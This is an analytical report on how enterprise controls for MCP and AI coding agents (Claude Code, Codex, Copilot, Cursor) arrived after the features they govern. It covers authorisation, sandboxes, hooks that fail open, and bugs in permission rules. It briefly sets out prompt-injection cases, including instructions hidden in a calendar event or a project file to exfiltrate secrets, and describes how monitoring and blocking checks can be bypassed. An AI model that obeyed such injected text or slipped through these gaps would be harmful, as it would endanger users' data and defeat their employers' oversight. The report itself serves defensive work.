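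Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorisation determines what the caller may do. Both were "not currently part of the core MCP specification", according to Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2024). The maintainers advised that remote servers authenticate every connection, but each client (the part of the agent's software that talks to a server) had to agree on a method with each server.

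The first version also told applications that they must get the user's explicit consent before running any tool. This "must" was in lower case, and the document gives words such as "MUST" their formal meaning only in capitals, so this was not a formal requirement. The formal instruction, a "SHOULD", was to build consent into applications. The maintainers acknowledged that "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". Model Context Protocol shows that this sentence was still in the specification in June 2026.

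A request to run a tool contains the tool's name and its arguments, such as the text of a database query. It includes no proof that a person approved it, so the server receives the same message whether or not the application asked the user. Asking for consent is therefore a recommendation that a careless application can ignore. The server can, however, check an access token and refuse any request that lacks a valid one.

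### Signing in to a remote server

On 26 March 2025, the maintainers added an authorisation framework based on OAuth 2.1, a standard that lets a program act for a user without learning the user's password. Suppose a developer asks an agent to file a bug report in a remote issue tracker. Under the rules in Model Context Protocol (2025), the sign-in works roughly like this:

1. The client sends a request, and the server refuses it with the error code 401, which means that the caller has to sign in.
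2. The client looks up the tracker's sign-in address. If it has never used this service before, it may be able to register itself automatically.
3. The client opens a browser, where the developer signs in and approves the agent's access.
4. The browser returns a code, which the client exchanges for an access token. An extra check, called PKCE, stops someone who intercepts the code from using it.
5. The client attaches the token to every request, and the server refuses the request if the token is invalid or has expired.

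The tracker's owner could now keep strangers out, and the developer could decide whether the agent got access. The developer's employer had no part in that decision, so this was not yet an admin control.

The authorisation framework was also optional, and the maintainers said local servers should not follow it but should take credentials from the environment, meaning settings on the developer's machine. Authorisation was still not mandatory under the July 2026 revision, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs. An operator who skips it gives up an audit trail as well as access control, because a server that can't identify its callers can't record who did what. The protocol's documentation lists the need for such an audit among the reasons to add authorisation.

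It is unclear how many public servers adopted the authorisation framework. NHI Management Group cites *The State of MCP Server Security 2025* as finding that 53 per cent of MCP servers expose credentials, but this does not measure authorisation. A server can check every caller's token and still leave its own database password in a readable file. A direct test would be to send each public server requests without a token and count the refusals. The requests would have to include running a tool as well as listing the tools, because a server might require a token only to run one. Server owners have had a common method since March 2025, but without such a count it is unclear when they began to use it.

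### Why a tool's label is not a control

The March 2025 revision also introduced annotations, labels that describe how a tool behaves. A server can mark a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat, or able to reach outside systems. An application might run a read-only tool automatically but ask the user before running a destructive one.

However, the server's author writes the labels, so a malicious server can mark a tool as read-only and use it to delete files. During the original review, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a label that it couldn't trust, according to Model Context Protocol (2026). Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore labels from untrusted servers. The maintainers compromised by calling every label a hint, telling clients to distrust hints from untrusted servers, and letting each client decide how much weight to give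 each hint.

The Model Context Protocol has cautious defaults for tools that lack labels describing what they do. Clients should assume that such a tool can make changes, destroy data and reach outside systems. But clients vary in how strictly they follow these defaults, and many servers don't label their tools.

Labels are more useful when a company runs both the agent and the server, because it can check that the labels are accurate. But an accurate label on one tool can't show what several tools can do together. In one demonstration, researchers put malicious instructions in the description of a Google Calendar event. An agent that read the event through an MCP server and could also run code on the user's computer might follow the instructions. The danger came from combining calendar access, which seems harmless on its own, with the ability to run code.

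By March 2026, five proposals for more labels or related features were open, including one written jointly by GitHub and OpenAI staff. Some would mark tools that handle secrets or return untrusted content, so that a client could require more approvals after such a tool had run. None of the five was on the Model Context Protocol's list of accepted and final proposals in late November 2026. The maintainers advise companies that need a guarantee to use network controls or a sandbox.

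### The revisions of 2025 and 2026

The sign-in design changed again on 18 June 2025, 84 days after the March rules. Under those rules, an MCP server could act as its own login service, which meant handling user accounts and issuing tokens. Parecki (2025), an identity specialist who contributed to the specification, explained that a separate authorisation server would do both tasks instead. A company could therefore use a login service it already had.

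The maintainers also required clients to name the server they want a token for. Model Context Protocol (2025) says this is meant to stop malicious servers from obtaining tokens. If a token worked everywhere, a dishonest server that received it could use it to read the developer's data at another service. This protection came 205 days after MCP's first release, though MCP had no standard token to protect until March.

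The same revision introduced elicitation, which lets a server ask the user for information during a task. Servers sometimes need a password or an API key, and typing one into the agent's application exposes it to that application. On 25 November 2025, 160 days later, the maintainers let servers send the user to a web page instead, so that the application never receives what the user enters there. According to Model Context Protocol's *One Year of MCP* (2025), there had been no good alternative to entering credentials in the application "until now".

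According to Model Context Protocol, the November revision also let servers request additional permissions when a task needs them, so users don't have to grant everything at the first sign-in. It added security requirements for clients that install local servers, exactly a year after Anthropic launched MCP with local servers as its main use. But it also expanded what servers could do, letting them use tools when they send requests to the client's model and, as an experiment, run longer tasks in the background.

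The only revision of 2026 so far came out on 28 July. It was still current on 4 November, according to *MCP OAuth 2.1*, a guide from the authorisation vendor Permit.io. Clients must now check which login service sent a reply before they redeem the code it contains. One client may deal with dozens of servers, and an attacker who controls one login service could otherwise trick the client into sending it a code meant for another. For now, a client has to verify the sender's identity only if the reply includes it, so a reply that omits it can be accepted unchecked. Under plans in Model Context Protocol (2026), a future version will require clients to reject such replies.

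Another change helps companies that route their agents' traffic through a gateway, a checkpoint between the agents and outside servers. Each request over HTTP must now state the operation and the tool's name in its headers, and the server must reject the request if the headers don't match the contents. A gateway can refuse every call to a tool named `delete_file` without reading the rest of the message. A gateway that allows some deletions and blocks others must also check which file the agent wants to delete. Server authors can copy a tool's arguments into the headers too, according to Model Context Protocol (2026). Messages to local servers don't normally pass through such a gateway.

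The July revision also made MCP Apps, which lets a server display an interactive page inside the agent's application, an official extension. Actions started from such a page go through the same consent and audit steps as ordinary tool calls. By reusing these steps, the maintainers avoided another delay between a capability and its controls.

### Central control of connections

On 4 June 2025, ten weeks after the maintainers published the first sign-in framework, Parecki (2025) proposed an admin control in *Enable enterprise IdP policy controls during MCP OAuth flows*. It would give administrators "visibility and control" over the MCP servers that people in their organisation could use.

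Without it, every employee had to connect to every service separately. According to Model Context Protocol, security teams had no central record of these connections, employees could link a personal account to a work tool by mistake, and an administrator had to revoke access at each service when someone left the company.

The proposal, now called Enterprise-Managed Authorization, moves the decision to the company's identity provider, the service that handles its employees' logins. For example, when an employee signs in to Claude with her work account, Claude asks the identity provider for a signed statement that she may use the issue tracker. If her group has permission, Claude exchanges the statement for an access token from the tracker's login service. She sees no consent screen, and she can't approve a connection that the administrator has refused.

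The maintainers introduced this as an optional extension to MCP on 25 November 2025, 174 days after the proposal. According to AI Beat (2026), they declared it stable on 18 June 2026. That was 379 days after the proposal and 570 days after MCP's first release.

The extension works only where the agent, the identity provider and the outside service have all adopted it, and support was still limited when the specification became stable. That day, Okta (2026) described Claude's support as a beta programme. Okta, where Parecki works, was the only identity provider supported at launch, and seven services accepted its statements. One of them, Atlassian, described its support as a private beta. VS Code also added the extension. According to the login vendor WorkOS, Anthropic later made its support generally available and added Datadog, Notion and Slack.

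The extension also leaves some connections uncontrolled. A local server doesn't use the sign-in process, and a remote server that's open to anyone doesn't contact the identity provider. To block these connections, a company still needs an allowlist in the agent itself. Claude Code and VS Code added allowlists in October and November 2025, seven to eight months before the extension became stable.

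The identity provider controls whether an employee may connect, and the token can reflect her role, but nobody checks each later action against company policy. If she has permission to close tickets, her agent could close all of them by mistake. A blocking hook could prevent that.

### Audit records across servers

An agent might read a customer's record through one MCP server and post it in a public chat through another. Each server may log its own call, but an investigator needs to know that both calls belonged to the same task.

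By March 2026, companies had raised problems with audit trails, which the maintainers listed first among the difficulties businesses were having with the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The MCP roadmap published that month listed "enterprise readiness" as one of four priorities, and the least defined of them. It had no working group, and the maintainers asked the affected companies to help define the work.

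The July 2026 revision partly addressed this problem by documenting how to attach a shared identifier to a request, so that a trace can follow a tool call from the agent through the MCP server to any other service the server uses. The change was proposed on 25 April 2025 and took 459 days to reach a published revision, although several software kits for building MCP products already supported the idea. The investigator could use the identifier to match entries from the two servers' logs, but only if both servers keep a log and include the identifier in it.

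The maintainers deprecated MCP's own logging feature in the same revision. The feature let servers send messages about their work to the client. The maintainers recommend OpenTelemetry instead, but the old feature will keep working for at least a year.

Bloomberg, the financial data company, presented a proposal for interceptors in a talk at the MCP Dev Summit on 3 April 2026. Interceptors are standard checkpoints that can inspect or change messages between an agent and its tools. The Model Context Protocol's *Interceptors Charter* divides them into validators, which pass or reject a message, and mutators, which alter it, for example by removing personal data. An interceptor could also write each call to an audit log.

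Companies can already build such checkpoints, but a checkpoint built for one product may not work with another. A company that uses five agents and wants four kinds of check may have to build twenty integrations. With a common standard, nine would be enough, one for each agent and one for each check.

The proposal dates from November 2025. The maintainers chartered a working group on 21 April 2026, led by three people from Bloomberg and one from Saxo Bank. The next day they closed the original proposal and replaced it with a revised one, according to *ADR-005*, a design document from the independent project MCP Hangar. The revised proposal was still not on the list of accepted and final proposals by late November.

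| Request | Proposed | Specified | Available in software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central control of connections | 4 June 2025 | Extension introduced 25 November 2025, stable 18 June 2026 | Claude, beta, 18 June 2026 |
| Shared identifiers for tracing | 25 April 2025 | 28 July 2026 | Several software kits before July 2026 |
| Standard interceptors, including for audit logs | November 2025 | Not by late November 2026 | Experimental code and independent proxies |

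Audit trails were also missing from the summary of the next roadmap, which Soria Parra (2026) announced on 22 August in *The New MCP Roadmap*. According to Model Context Protocol, most of the enterprise work since March had gone into authorisation. The roadmap's five new priorities include a standard way for servers to recognise agents that work while no user is present, which would help an audit by showing which agent had made a call.

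### Starting small

The maintainers have defended a minimal protocol on principle. In their anniversary post, the maintainer Tadas Antanavicius praised the community's focus on "not designing ahead of need". The March 2026 roadmap assigned most enterprise features to optional extensions to avoid making the base protocol "heavier for everyone else". For example, a hobbyist whose agent reads notes on her own laptop does not need a corporate identity provider.

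The history of MCP's sign-in framework gives some support to leaving it out of the first version. In March 2025 the maintainers strongly recommended automatic client registration. Within three months they separated login services from MCP servers, and in July 2026 they deprecated the registration method they had chosen. If they had settled these details in the first version, before anyone had run many remote servers, they would probably have had more mistakes to undo.

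But the need for authentication was clear from the first version, which supported remote connections and advised server authors to authenticate them. The maintainers could have published an experimental sign-in method at the same time and revised it later, as they did with background tasks. Tasks entered the specification as an experiment 36 days after somebody proposed them, while central control of connections took 174 days to become an extension. Both arrived in the same November revision, and the difference comes from when people proposed them, so the comparison is a little unfair. A harmless proposal to give tools icons took 133 days to reach that revision.

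Leaving policy to applications works well when one application can enforce it alone. For example, Anthropic didn't need anyone else's agreement to add an MCP allowlist to Claude Code. But an agent can't prove to an outside service which employee it represents unless both sides accept the same kind of proof, and it can't make that service record a shared identifier. When the protocol is late to add controls that depend on both sides, it is harder for a vendor to fill the gap on its own.

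Interceptors fall somewhere in between. MCP Hangar already offers a proxy that can log, warn about or block MCP traffic, so a company can inspect its agents' calls before the standard arrives. But it would have to choose a proxy, connect its agents to it, and perhaps repeat the work if the eventual standard differs.

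## Which protections shipped with the capability, and has the delay shortened?

OpenAI and GitHub launched cloud coding agents three days apart in May 2025, and both restricted them at or very close to launch. OpenAI blocked its agent's internet access. GitHub kept its agent off for companies until an administrator enabled it, so at least one important admin control was not delayed.

### Copilot's cloud agent

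GitHub (2025) announced Copilot coding agent on 19 May 2025. By 1 June, GitHub's *Making Copilot coding agent available to enterprise members* described it as disabled by default for users with a Copilot licence. This control therefore shipped 0 to 13 days after the agent, and probably on the same day, because switching the agent off for everyone after launch would almost certainly have interrupted people's work.

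An administrator could choose "Enabled", "Disabled" or "No policy", the last of which let each organisation within the enterprise decide. A separate policy, also off by default, covered external MCP servers. If a company did nothing at launch, its developers could not use the agent through their company licences. By contrast, agent mode in editors went without its own account policy for up to 214 days.

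The launch policy restricted which people could use the agent but not which repositories they could use it in. If a contractor had her own Copilot Pro+ subscription and access to a company's repository, the company's policy did not restrict her, as GitHub acknowledged during the preview, so she could use the agent on the company's code. The agent was available in every repository by default, and to stop her, an administrator had to block it in that repository or in all of them. Administrators could select repositories on a settings page, but they could not automate this until 24 March 2026, 309 days after launch, when GitHub previewed an API for it (*Manage Copilot coding agent repository access via the API*, 2026).

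The agent also has a firewall that limits which internet addresses it can reach. By 15 July 2025 it was on by default, according to GitHub's *Configure internet access for Copilot coding agent* (2025). From that day, each repository's settings page had options to add permitted addresses, replace GitHub's recommended list with a stricter one, or turn the firewall off.

GitHub gave organisations central control of these separate firewalls on 3 April 2026, 319 days after the agent's launch (*Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent*, 2026). Organisation administrators can now keep the firewall on in every repository and stop repository administrators from adding addresses. By default, repository administrators still control these settings.

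### Codex's sandbox

OpenAI released the cloud version of Codex on 16 May 2025. Measured from that date, the lag for its usage logs is 209 days. Each task runs in its own container, an isolated environment on OpenAI's servers that holds a copy of the user's code. A setup script written by the user first installs what the project needs. Codex then loses its internet connection before the model starts work, according to OpenAI's *Codex system card* (2025).

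The order of these steps matters. Suppose a project file contains hidden instructions to send the passwords in `.env` to a stranger's website. The model might follow them and run `curl`, but the command would fail because the container has no internet connection. The model could still delete or damage files in the container, but not those on the developer's laptop. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* confirms that the agent could not reach external websites, APIs or other services.

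For the first 18 days, this restriction worked much like an admin control because employees could not turn it off, although no administrator had set it. On 3 June, OpenAI let users on the Plus, Pro and Team plans enable internet access for chosen environments, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Codex Agent Codes, Fixes Bugs, and Writes Tests for ‘Legitimate Tasks’*. Access stayed off by default. Enterprise customers did not get the option, so their companies did not yet need a control to block it. It is unclear whether administrators on the Team plan could block access.

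The terminal version of Codex runs on the developer's own machine, so it has to rely on the operating system to confine commands. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*, found that it used Apple's Seatbelt on a Mac and two kernel features, Landlock and seccomp, on Linux. These let the agent write only to folders the user had approved and blocked outgoing network connections by default. The analysis dates from December 2025, eight months after the terminal version launched, so it is weaker evidence of the protections at launch than OpenAI's own documents are for the cloud version.

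Windows users waited longer for a robust sandbox. Codex still lacked one on Windows in September 2025, and users had to choose between too much access and too little functionality, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *How OpenAI Limits Codex to Workspace Files, No Internet Access*. OpenAI later built its own Windows sandbox.

### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code's main protection in its first months was the permission prompt. Anthropic added a command for managing tool permissions three or four days after the first preview, so the program probably asked for approval before then.

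A permission prompt protects a developer who reads it but does much less for the employer, because the developer can approve a dangerous command, tell Claude Code not to ask again, or start it with `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. Companies can forbid that flag with a managed setting, which existed by 5 March 2026. The local Codex sandbox also gives the employer limited protection, because the developer chooses the sandbox mode unless the company has set requirements. Of the launch protections described here, only Copilot's "off until enabled" policy left the decision to an administrator.

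On 28 September 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions in the terminal and VS Code. In this mode, a classifier, usually a second model, checks each action that would otherwise need the developer's approval. A company can keep the old behaviour by setting a different default. Until 27 May, users had to consent before they could use auto mode.

Whether this weakened the protection is debatable. A developer who sees fifty prompts a day may stop reading them, while repetition doesn't affect the classifier. Five days before the change, Anthropic made the classifier review read-only and sandboxed commands when it runs on a server. But the classifier can misjudge an action, and a company that relied on a person approving each risky command lost that safeguard unless an administrator had already set the mode.

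The classifier's decisions were also hard to review afterwards. Claude Code's telemetry did not distinguish them from decisions made by ordinary permission rules until 15 October, 17 days after auto mode became the default and at least 202 days after it first appeared in the changelog.

A newer approval prompt lasted only a few weeks in auto mode. On 1 October 2026, Anthropic introduced mods, plugins that can change deeper parts of Claude Code. Claude can write a mod during a session, and by 19 October Claude Code prompted the developer before turning it on. On 9 November, Anthropic removed that prompt in auto mode, even for companies that forbid commands outside the sandbox. A mod's tool calls no longer trigger prompts either, although company policies and rules that deny an action still apply to them.

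### How quickly new features got controls

The table below uses Anthropic's changelog to compare features and controls within one product, Claude Code. Each row pairs a feature with the earliest control aimed at it that can be dated.

| Capability and its date | Control and its date | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|
| Long commands continue in the background, 15 October 2025 | Switch to disable background tasks, 11 January 2026 | 88 |
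| Skills, 16 October 2025 | Setting to stop skills from running shell commands when they load, 2 April 2026 | 168 |
| Exceptions to the sandbox, 20 to 30 October 2025 | Company setting to forbid them, 30 October 2025 | 0 to 10 |
| Claude in Chrome, beta, 17 December 2025 | Organisation's off switch takes effect in Claude Code, 3 September 2026 | 260 |
| Agent teams, 5 February 2026 | Hook events for teams, 6 February 2026 | 1 |
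| Connectors from a user's Claude account, 18 February 2026 | Opt-out, 28 February 2026 | 10 |
| Remote Control for all users, 24 February 2026 | Organisation's restrictions, by 5 March 2026 | At most 9 |
| Scheduled tasks, 7 March 2026 | Off switch, 10 March 2026 | 3 |
| Forms from MCP servers, 14 March 2026 | Hooks that intercept them, same release | 0 |
| Channels, 19 March 2026 | Company allowlist of channel plugins, 26 March 2026 | 7 |
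| Messages between sessions, by 6 June 2026 | Setting to hold or refuse them, 7 August 2026 | At least 62 |
| Helper agents that start their own helpers, 10 June 2026 | Adjustable limit on depth, 21 July 2026 | 41 |
| MCP tasks in the terminal, 6 November 2026 | Switch to stop them moving to the background, same release | 0 |

The controls vary greatly in strength. The hooks for MCP forms are useful because a company's program can override what a user enters before the server receives it. The team hooks are weaker because they run when a helper becomes idle or finishes a task, and it may have done damage by then. But agent teams were also off by default. Several other controls are environment variables, which a developer can set for herself and an administrator can probably deliver through managed settings.

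Companies could restrict Remote Control within nine days of its general release, although the device switch came at least 49 days after the feature. Anthropic extended organisation-wide restrictions to the Team plan on 5 March, and Enterprise customers already had them.

A short lag can easily be an error, as the row for messages between sessions shows. Anthropic announced the feature and its setting together on 7 August, which would make the lag zero. But the 6 June entry describes stricter handling of messages from other sessions, so at least some users could already send them by then.

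### Slower controls for the same features

A company often needs more than the first control. Within ten days of releasing Claude Code's sandbox, Anthropic let companies forbid exceptions to it, but if the sandbox could not start, Claude Code would still run commands without it. A setting to make the program exit instead came on 25 March 2026, 156 days after the sandbox. Another setting, which refuses unapproved internet addresses without asking the developer, came after 277 days.

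On 29 September 2026, 344 days after the sandbox shipped, Anthropic stopped a project's settings from widening or turning off a sandbox that an administrator required. Anthropic's wording suggests that projects could previously do so in at least some cases, which would have left a gap in a control that had shipped quickly. The sandbox itself was late if it counts as a control on shell commands, because Claude Code could run those from its first preview, 238 days earlier.

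Remote Control followed the same pattern. Enterprise administrators could restrict it early, but they could not grant it to only some roles until 23 October 2026, 241 days after its general release.

Anthropic made Claude in Chrome, which lets the agent operate a web browser, generally available on 1 July 2026, but Claude Code did not follow an organisation's basic on/off setting for the feature until 64 days later. By September, companies that gave their developers a fixed set of MCP servers could block the browser indirectly through that restriction.

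### Whether the delay has shortened

The median lag in the table is 128 days for the four features released in late 2025, and between 3 and 7 days for the nine released in 2026. This drop is weak evidence that the delay has shortened, because the rows are not a fair sample. Several were included because their lags were short, and others were added later to find slow cases. The result also depends on which control is counted. If role permissions are counted as the control for Remote Control, its lag rises from at most 9 days to 241.

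Comparing whole months reduces this problem a little, although someone still has to decide which changelog entries count as new capabilities. In October 2025, Anthropic added plugins, skills and background commands to Claude Code. Their first specific controls came up to about 90, 168 and 88 days later, respectively. In March 2026, it added scheduled tasks, MCP forms and channels, and their first specific controls came 3, 0 and 7 days later. Two other features from that month, auto mode and a tool for running PowerShell commands on Windows, were initially off by default. However, rules that auto mode could never override arrived on 8 May, at least 42 days after the mode itself.

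A plausible explanation for the difference is that by then Anthropic, like Microsoft with VS Code's device policies, could add controls with little work to general systems it had already built. The control for MCP forms was two more hook events, the one for channels was another managed setting, and the one for scheduled tasks was a single environment variable, so none needed a new way to reach developers' machines. More frequent releases can't explain the difference, because the changelog lists releases on 16 days in October and 17 in March.

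This explanation is incomplete, because some controls that needed only one more setting were still slow to arrive. The skills setting took 168 days and the setting for a sandbox that fails to start took 156, though both are single entries in a settings file. Claude Code could fetch an organisation's restrictions on Remote Control by 5 March 2026, but did not apply the organisation's Chrome setting until 182 days later. A general system makes a quick control possible, but somebody still has to notice that the control is needed and prioritise it.

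Some of the apparent improvement may also come from newer features being smaller and needing simpler controls. Running shell commands and connecting to MCP servers gave the agent broad new powers, and Anthropic took at least 212 days to add an allowlist for servers. A scheduled task repeats work the agent could already do, and existing permission rules presumably still apply to each command.

The table understates recent delays because it leaves out features that still have no specific control. A control can also be removed after it ships. On 21 October 2026, Anthropic added a telemetry event to Claude Code for every tool call that a rule, hook, sandbox or safety check had stopped or questioned. A security team could have used the event to look for agents that repeatedly tried forbidden actions, but Claude Code stopped sending it six days later.

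The evidence for improvement is also limited to Anthropic. The best-protected Copilot and Codex launches were in May 2025, before most of the delays in the table, so the industry as a whole did not steadily improve. GitHub and OpenAI were still releasing late controls in 2026, including Codex's first blocking hook in March and Copilot's central firewall settings in April. A company using Claude Code could probably expect a basic switch for a new feature sooner in 2026 than in 2025, but the changelog does not support the same expectation for finer controls, such as permissions by role.

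## Do released controls cover everything the agent can do?

Anthropic released hooks for Claude Code in June 2025, but it took until October 2026 to add a general setting that blocks an action when a hook breaks. A control's release date shows when companies could start using it, but they also need to know what happens when it fails, which surfaces and tools it covers, and whether bugs stop it from working.

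### When a hook breaks

Suppose the online shop from the earlier example uses its hook in Claude Code to protect `orders-live`, the database of real orders, but the IT department installs the hook's script in the wrong folder. When the agent proposes deleting the orders, Claude Code can't find the script. By default, it shows an error notice and continues, according to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*. The ordinary permission rules still apply, so the developer might see a prompt, but the shop's own check doesn't run.

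A crash has the same effect, because a Python script that hits an unexpected error normally exits with code 1, and Claude Code treats only code 2 as a refusal. Anthropic warns about this because 1 is the usual failure code on Unix systems, so a script's author might expect it to block. If the script hangs, Claude Code cancels it after ten minutes by default and continues.

Windows is a partial exception, because some failed hooks block the action on machines without Git Bash (a Unix-style shell for Windows). If someone later installs Git Bash, those hooks can start letting actions through when they fail.

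On 8 October 2026, 465 days after the first hooks, Anthropic added a setting called `onFailure` for hooks that run a program or call a web address. If a company sets it to "block", Claude Code refuses the action when the hook can't start, crashes, runs out of time or returns an unreadable answer. Anthropic lists no such setting for hooks that call a tool on an MCP server, and Claude Code still allows the action if that tool returns an error.

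Companies can also build their own agents with Anthropic's Agent SDK, where a hook can be a callback, which is a function inside the company's program. Callbacks got the blocking option on 3 November 2026, 491 days after the first hooks were released and 26 days after the other hook types got the option. Callback hooks may have arrived after June 2025, so they lacked the option for at most 491 days.

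If a hook runs a program that crashes or returns an error code, Copilot blocks the action, even if the program has already printed "allow". But if the program takes too long (30 seconds by default), Copilot lets the action continue, according to GitHub. This timeout rule applies even to the policy hooks that administrators install. If a hook calls a web address instead, Copilot lets the action continue after any error.

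These failures matter more in Copilot's cloud agent, which never asks for approval. By default, its firewall allows connections only to GitHub's addresses. If a company's hook calls the company's own server, each call fails and lets the action through, so the hook blocks nothing until an administrator permits that address.

Cursor lets actions through by default when a hook crashes, times out or returns invalid output. A company can block these actions instead with the `failClosed` setting, which Cursor recommends for security-critical hooks on MCP tools.

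| Type of hook | If it crashes | If it times out | Option to block instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, program | Continues, with some exceptions on Windows | Continues, with some exceptions on Windows | Since 8 October 2026 |
| Claude Code, web address | Continues | Continues | Since 8 October 2026 |
| Agent SDK, callback | Continues | Blocks | Since 3 November 2026 |
| Copilot, program | Blocks | Continues | None for timeouts |
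| Copilot, web address | Continues | Continues | None listed |
| Cursor, program | Continues | Continues | Yes, release date unclear |

### When company settings don't load

Codex can start without the rules an administrator has set in OpenAI's cloud. When a developer starts Codex, it checks for a saved copy of those rules. If the copy is missing, expired, damaged or tied to another account, Codex tries to download a new one. If the download fails, Codex "continues without the managed requirements layer", according to OpenAI.

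An offline laptop usually can't reach OpenAI's models either, so this matters mainly when the settings service fails but the model service keeps working. A company can reduce the risk by also putting its rules in a file on each machine, since Codex combines rules from both places. A contractor's personal laptop probably won't have that file.

Claude Code can also start without current server settings. PromptArmor's *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml* describes an option that companies can turn on to make it exit instead. On a new machine, this option presumably has to come from a local file or device management, because a setting stored only on Anthropic's server would be unavailable if the download failed.

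On 29 September 2026, Anthropic changed how Claude Code behaves when a Team or Enterprise customer's policy can't load at startup. Claude Code now withholds only its web-page reader until the policy arrives, and the rest of the program stays available. Since 3 November, the Code tab in Claude's desktop app has shown a notice when the customer's remote settings haven't loaded.

### The case for failing open

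Many hooks have nothing to do with safety. If a script that formats code crashes, few developers would want the agent to stop working, so it makes sense to let the action continue.

A safety check can disrupt work when it blocks the agent. In *Agent Shell hard-locks*, a post on Cursor's forum, a user reported that a hook with `failClosed` had locked the agent out of its shell. The user suspected that this happened because a part of Cursor was not ready when the hook needed it. The shell often recovered within minutes, but if a company had the same setting on a thousand machines, a brief fault in the editor could interrupt work on many of them.

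Anthropic's `onFailure` setting has no effect on hooks that run when Claude is about to finish. Blocking at that moment would be pointless because it sends Claude back to work, and Anthropic notes that "Claude can't repair a hook that won't run".

These are good reasons to let companies choose for each hook, as Cursor and Claude Code now do. They are weaker reasons for Copilot to allow an action whenever an administrator's policy hook times out, because the administrator can't change that. GitHub may want to keep a slow check from stopping developers' work, but an agent can often continue after a refusal. For example, since 23 September 2026, Claude Code in auto mode has waited two minutes for someone to approve certain dangerous deletions. If nobody answers, it denies the command and suggests that Claude rewrite it, so the session continues.

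### Gaps between surfaces and tools

A control that works correctly may still cover only some of the agent's actions. In Codex, an administrator can forbid the agent to read files such as `.env`, and developers can't weaken the ban. On Windows, according to OpenAI, the ban applies only to Codex's own file tools, not to the shell commands it runs. A company with both Macs and Windows machines could therefore get different protection on each from the same rule. Similarly, in November 2025, Copilot's MCP registry restricted developers in VS Code but not in Visual Studio.

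Cursor's cloud agents support most of its hooks, but not the one that runs specifically before an MCP tool. A company may be able to use the general hook for all tools instead. Cloud agents also sometimes begin with a few read-only turns to explore the code, and no hooks run during those turns. The agent can't change files then, but a hook meant to keep sensitive files from the model wouldn't run.

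Two threads on Cursor's forum suggest that hooks can fail to run even where Cursor supports them. In *Hooks not firing. Cannot have guardrails*, a user reported that an August 2026 version of Cursor's terminal program ran none of their personal hooks on Windows. Turning on `failClosed` made no difference, apparently because Cursor never tried to run the hooks. A reply in *Unstable Cursor Hooks* acknowledged that some built-in tools don't trigger the general hook, and warned against relying on a model's account of which hooks had run. The threads don't show how common these faults are.

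In Claude Code, a hook written for one tool can also fail to cover another tool that does the same job. Claude usually runs shell commands with the Bash tool, but it can also start them with the Monitor tool. According to Anthropic, hooks written for Bash have applied to Monitor's commands only since version 2.1.314, released in autumn 2026.

A policy can also apply to one part of a product before another. On 9 November 2026, the browser tools that Claude's desktop app supplies to Claude Code began to follow a company's off switch for Claude in Chrome, 67 days after Claude Code itself did.

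Changing how settings reach a machine can switch off a working hook. Some companies run Claude Code's cloud sessions on their own servers and keep managed hooks in a file there. By default, Claude Code ignores the hooks in that file if the company also sends managed settings from Anthropic's server or through device management. An administrator who adopts either route can keep the hooks running by copying them into the new settings.

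A vendor can also narrow a control's coverage on purpose. On 20 October 2026, Anthropic stopped applying its MCP allowlist to some local servers that administrators had deployed. A server that the allowlist had blocked could then start after an update. The risk is probably small because an administrator had chosen to deploy the server, but a company that relied on the allowlist to block the server would have to add it to the denylist.

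### Mods

Mods, the plugins that Anthropic launched on 1 October 2026, raise new questions about what the controls cover. According to Anthropic, their hooks are JavaScript functions that run inside Claude Code's own process, whereas an ordinary command hook is a separate program.

A mod can add commands, draw panels and offer new tools to the model. By mid-October, it could also rewrite the instructions that Claude Code gives to some helper agents. Since 14 October, a mod has also been able to make the session transcript record queued prompts differently from how Claude Code sent them. An investigator relying on that transcript would need to know which mods were running.

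Company settings affect mods in different ways:

| Company setting | Effect on mods |
|---|---|
| Marketplace allowlist | Can keep out a stranger's mod, but probably not one that Claude writes during a session |
| Company's own hooks only | Blocks ordinary plugin hooks, but its effect on mods is unclear |
| Ban on commands outside the sandbox | Does not stop Claude from turning on a mod it wrote, in auto mode or when the developer has turned off permission checks |
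| Approved internet addresses only | Same as for the sandbox ban |

The last two rows follow from the change of 9 November 2026, when Anthropic removed the prompt for such mods. Anthropic had started recording the developer's answer to that prompt five days earlier, 34 days after mods launched. In auto mode, there is now no answer to record. Mods that Claude writes don't load at all in a stricter mode called `dontAsk`.

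Mods also give companies new controls. Since 19 October, a mod that a company installs through managed settings has been able to turn one of the company's settings into an upper limit, such as a limit on how long Claude Code keeps old session data. A mod can also require a person to approve an action, and Claude Code refuses the action if nobody is available. This is stronger than an ordinary approval request, which a classifier can sometimes answer.

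Anthropic lets only mods that companies install read images attached to a prompt or find out how the user has signed in. Since 14 October, Claude Code has also listed the mod hooks it skips on machines an organisation manages. Anthropic added some controls within three weeks of launching mods, but an administrator still has to check several settings to know exactly what a mod can do.

### Rules that did not work as written

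Claude Code's managed settings override a developer's own, although a developer's stricter value sometimes still applies. Because of bugs, Claude Code may fail to apply a rule that the administrator wrote correctly.

| Date of fix | What did not work correctly |
|---|---|
| 25 July 2025 | Permission checks for shell commands in custom slash commands |
| 5 September 2025 | Permission rules for file paths on Windows |
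| 3 June 2026 | Rules for some web domains, and again for file paths on Windows |
| 4 June 2026 | Rules protecting folders in the user's home directory, and companies' managed permission rules |
| 8 October 2026 | Some hooks that ask a model to judge an action |
| 14 October 2026 | Rules meant to allow only one MCP server |

*Claude Code v2.1.162 to v2.1.165 Major Updates* (Ishikawa, 2026) describes the June fixes. The most serious fault for companies was that, in some circumstances, Claude Code ignored managed permission rules for a whole session. A company might have had the right settings on its server but no working restriction.

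Windows path rules needed two fixes, 271 days apart. The fixes may have addressed different faults, but some of these rules still didn't work after the first fix in September.

Failing closed blocks an action when a hook crashes or times out, but it doesn't help when a hook runs normally and returns a valid but wrong answer. The October fault in model-judged hooks could cause such answers. Companies can write these hooks as instructions that start with words like "Block commands that", and until the fix, the hooks could allow what they should have blocked.

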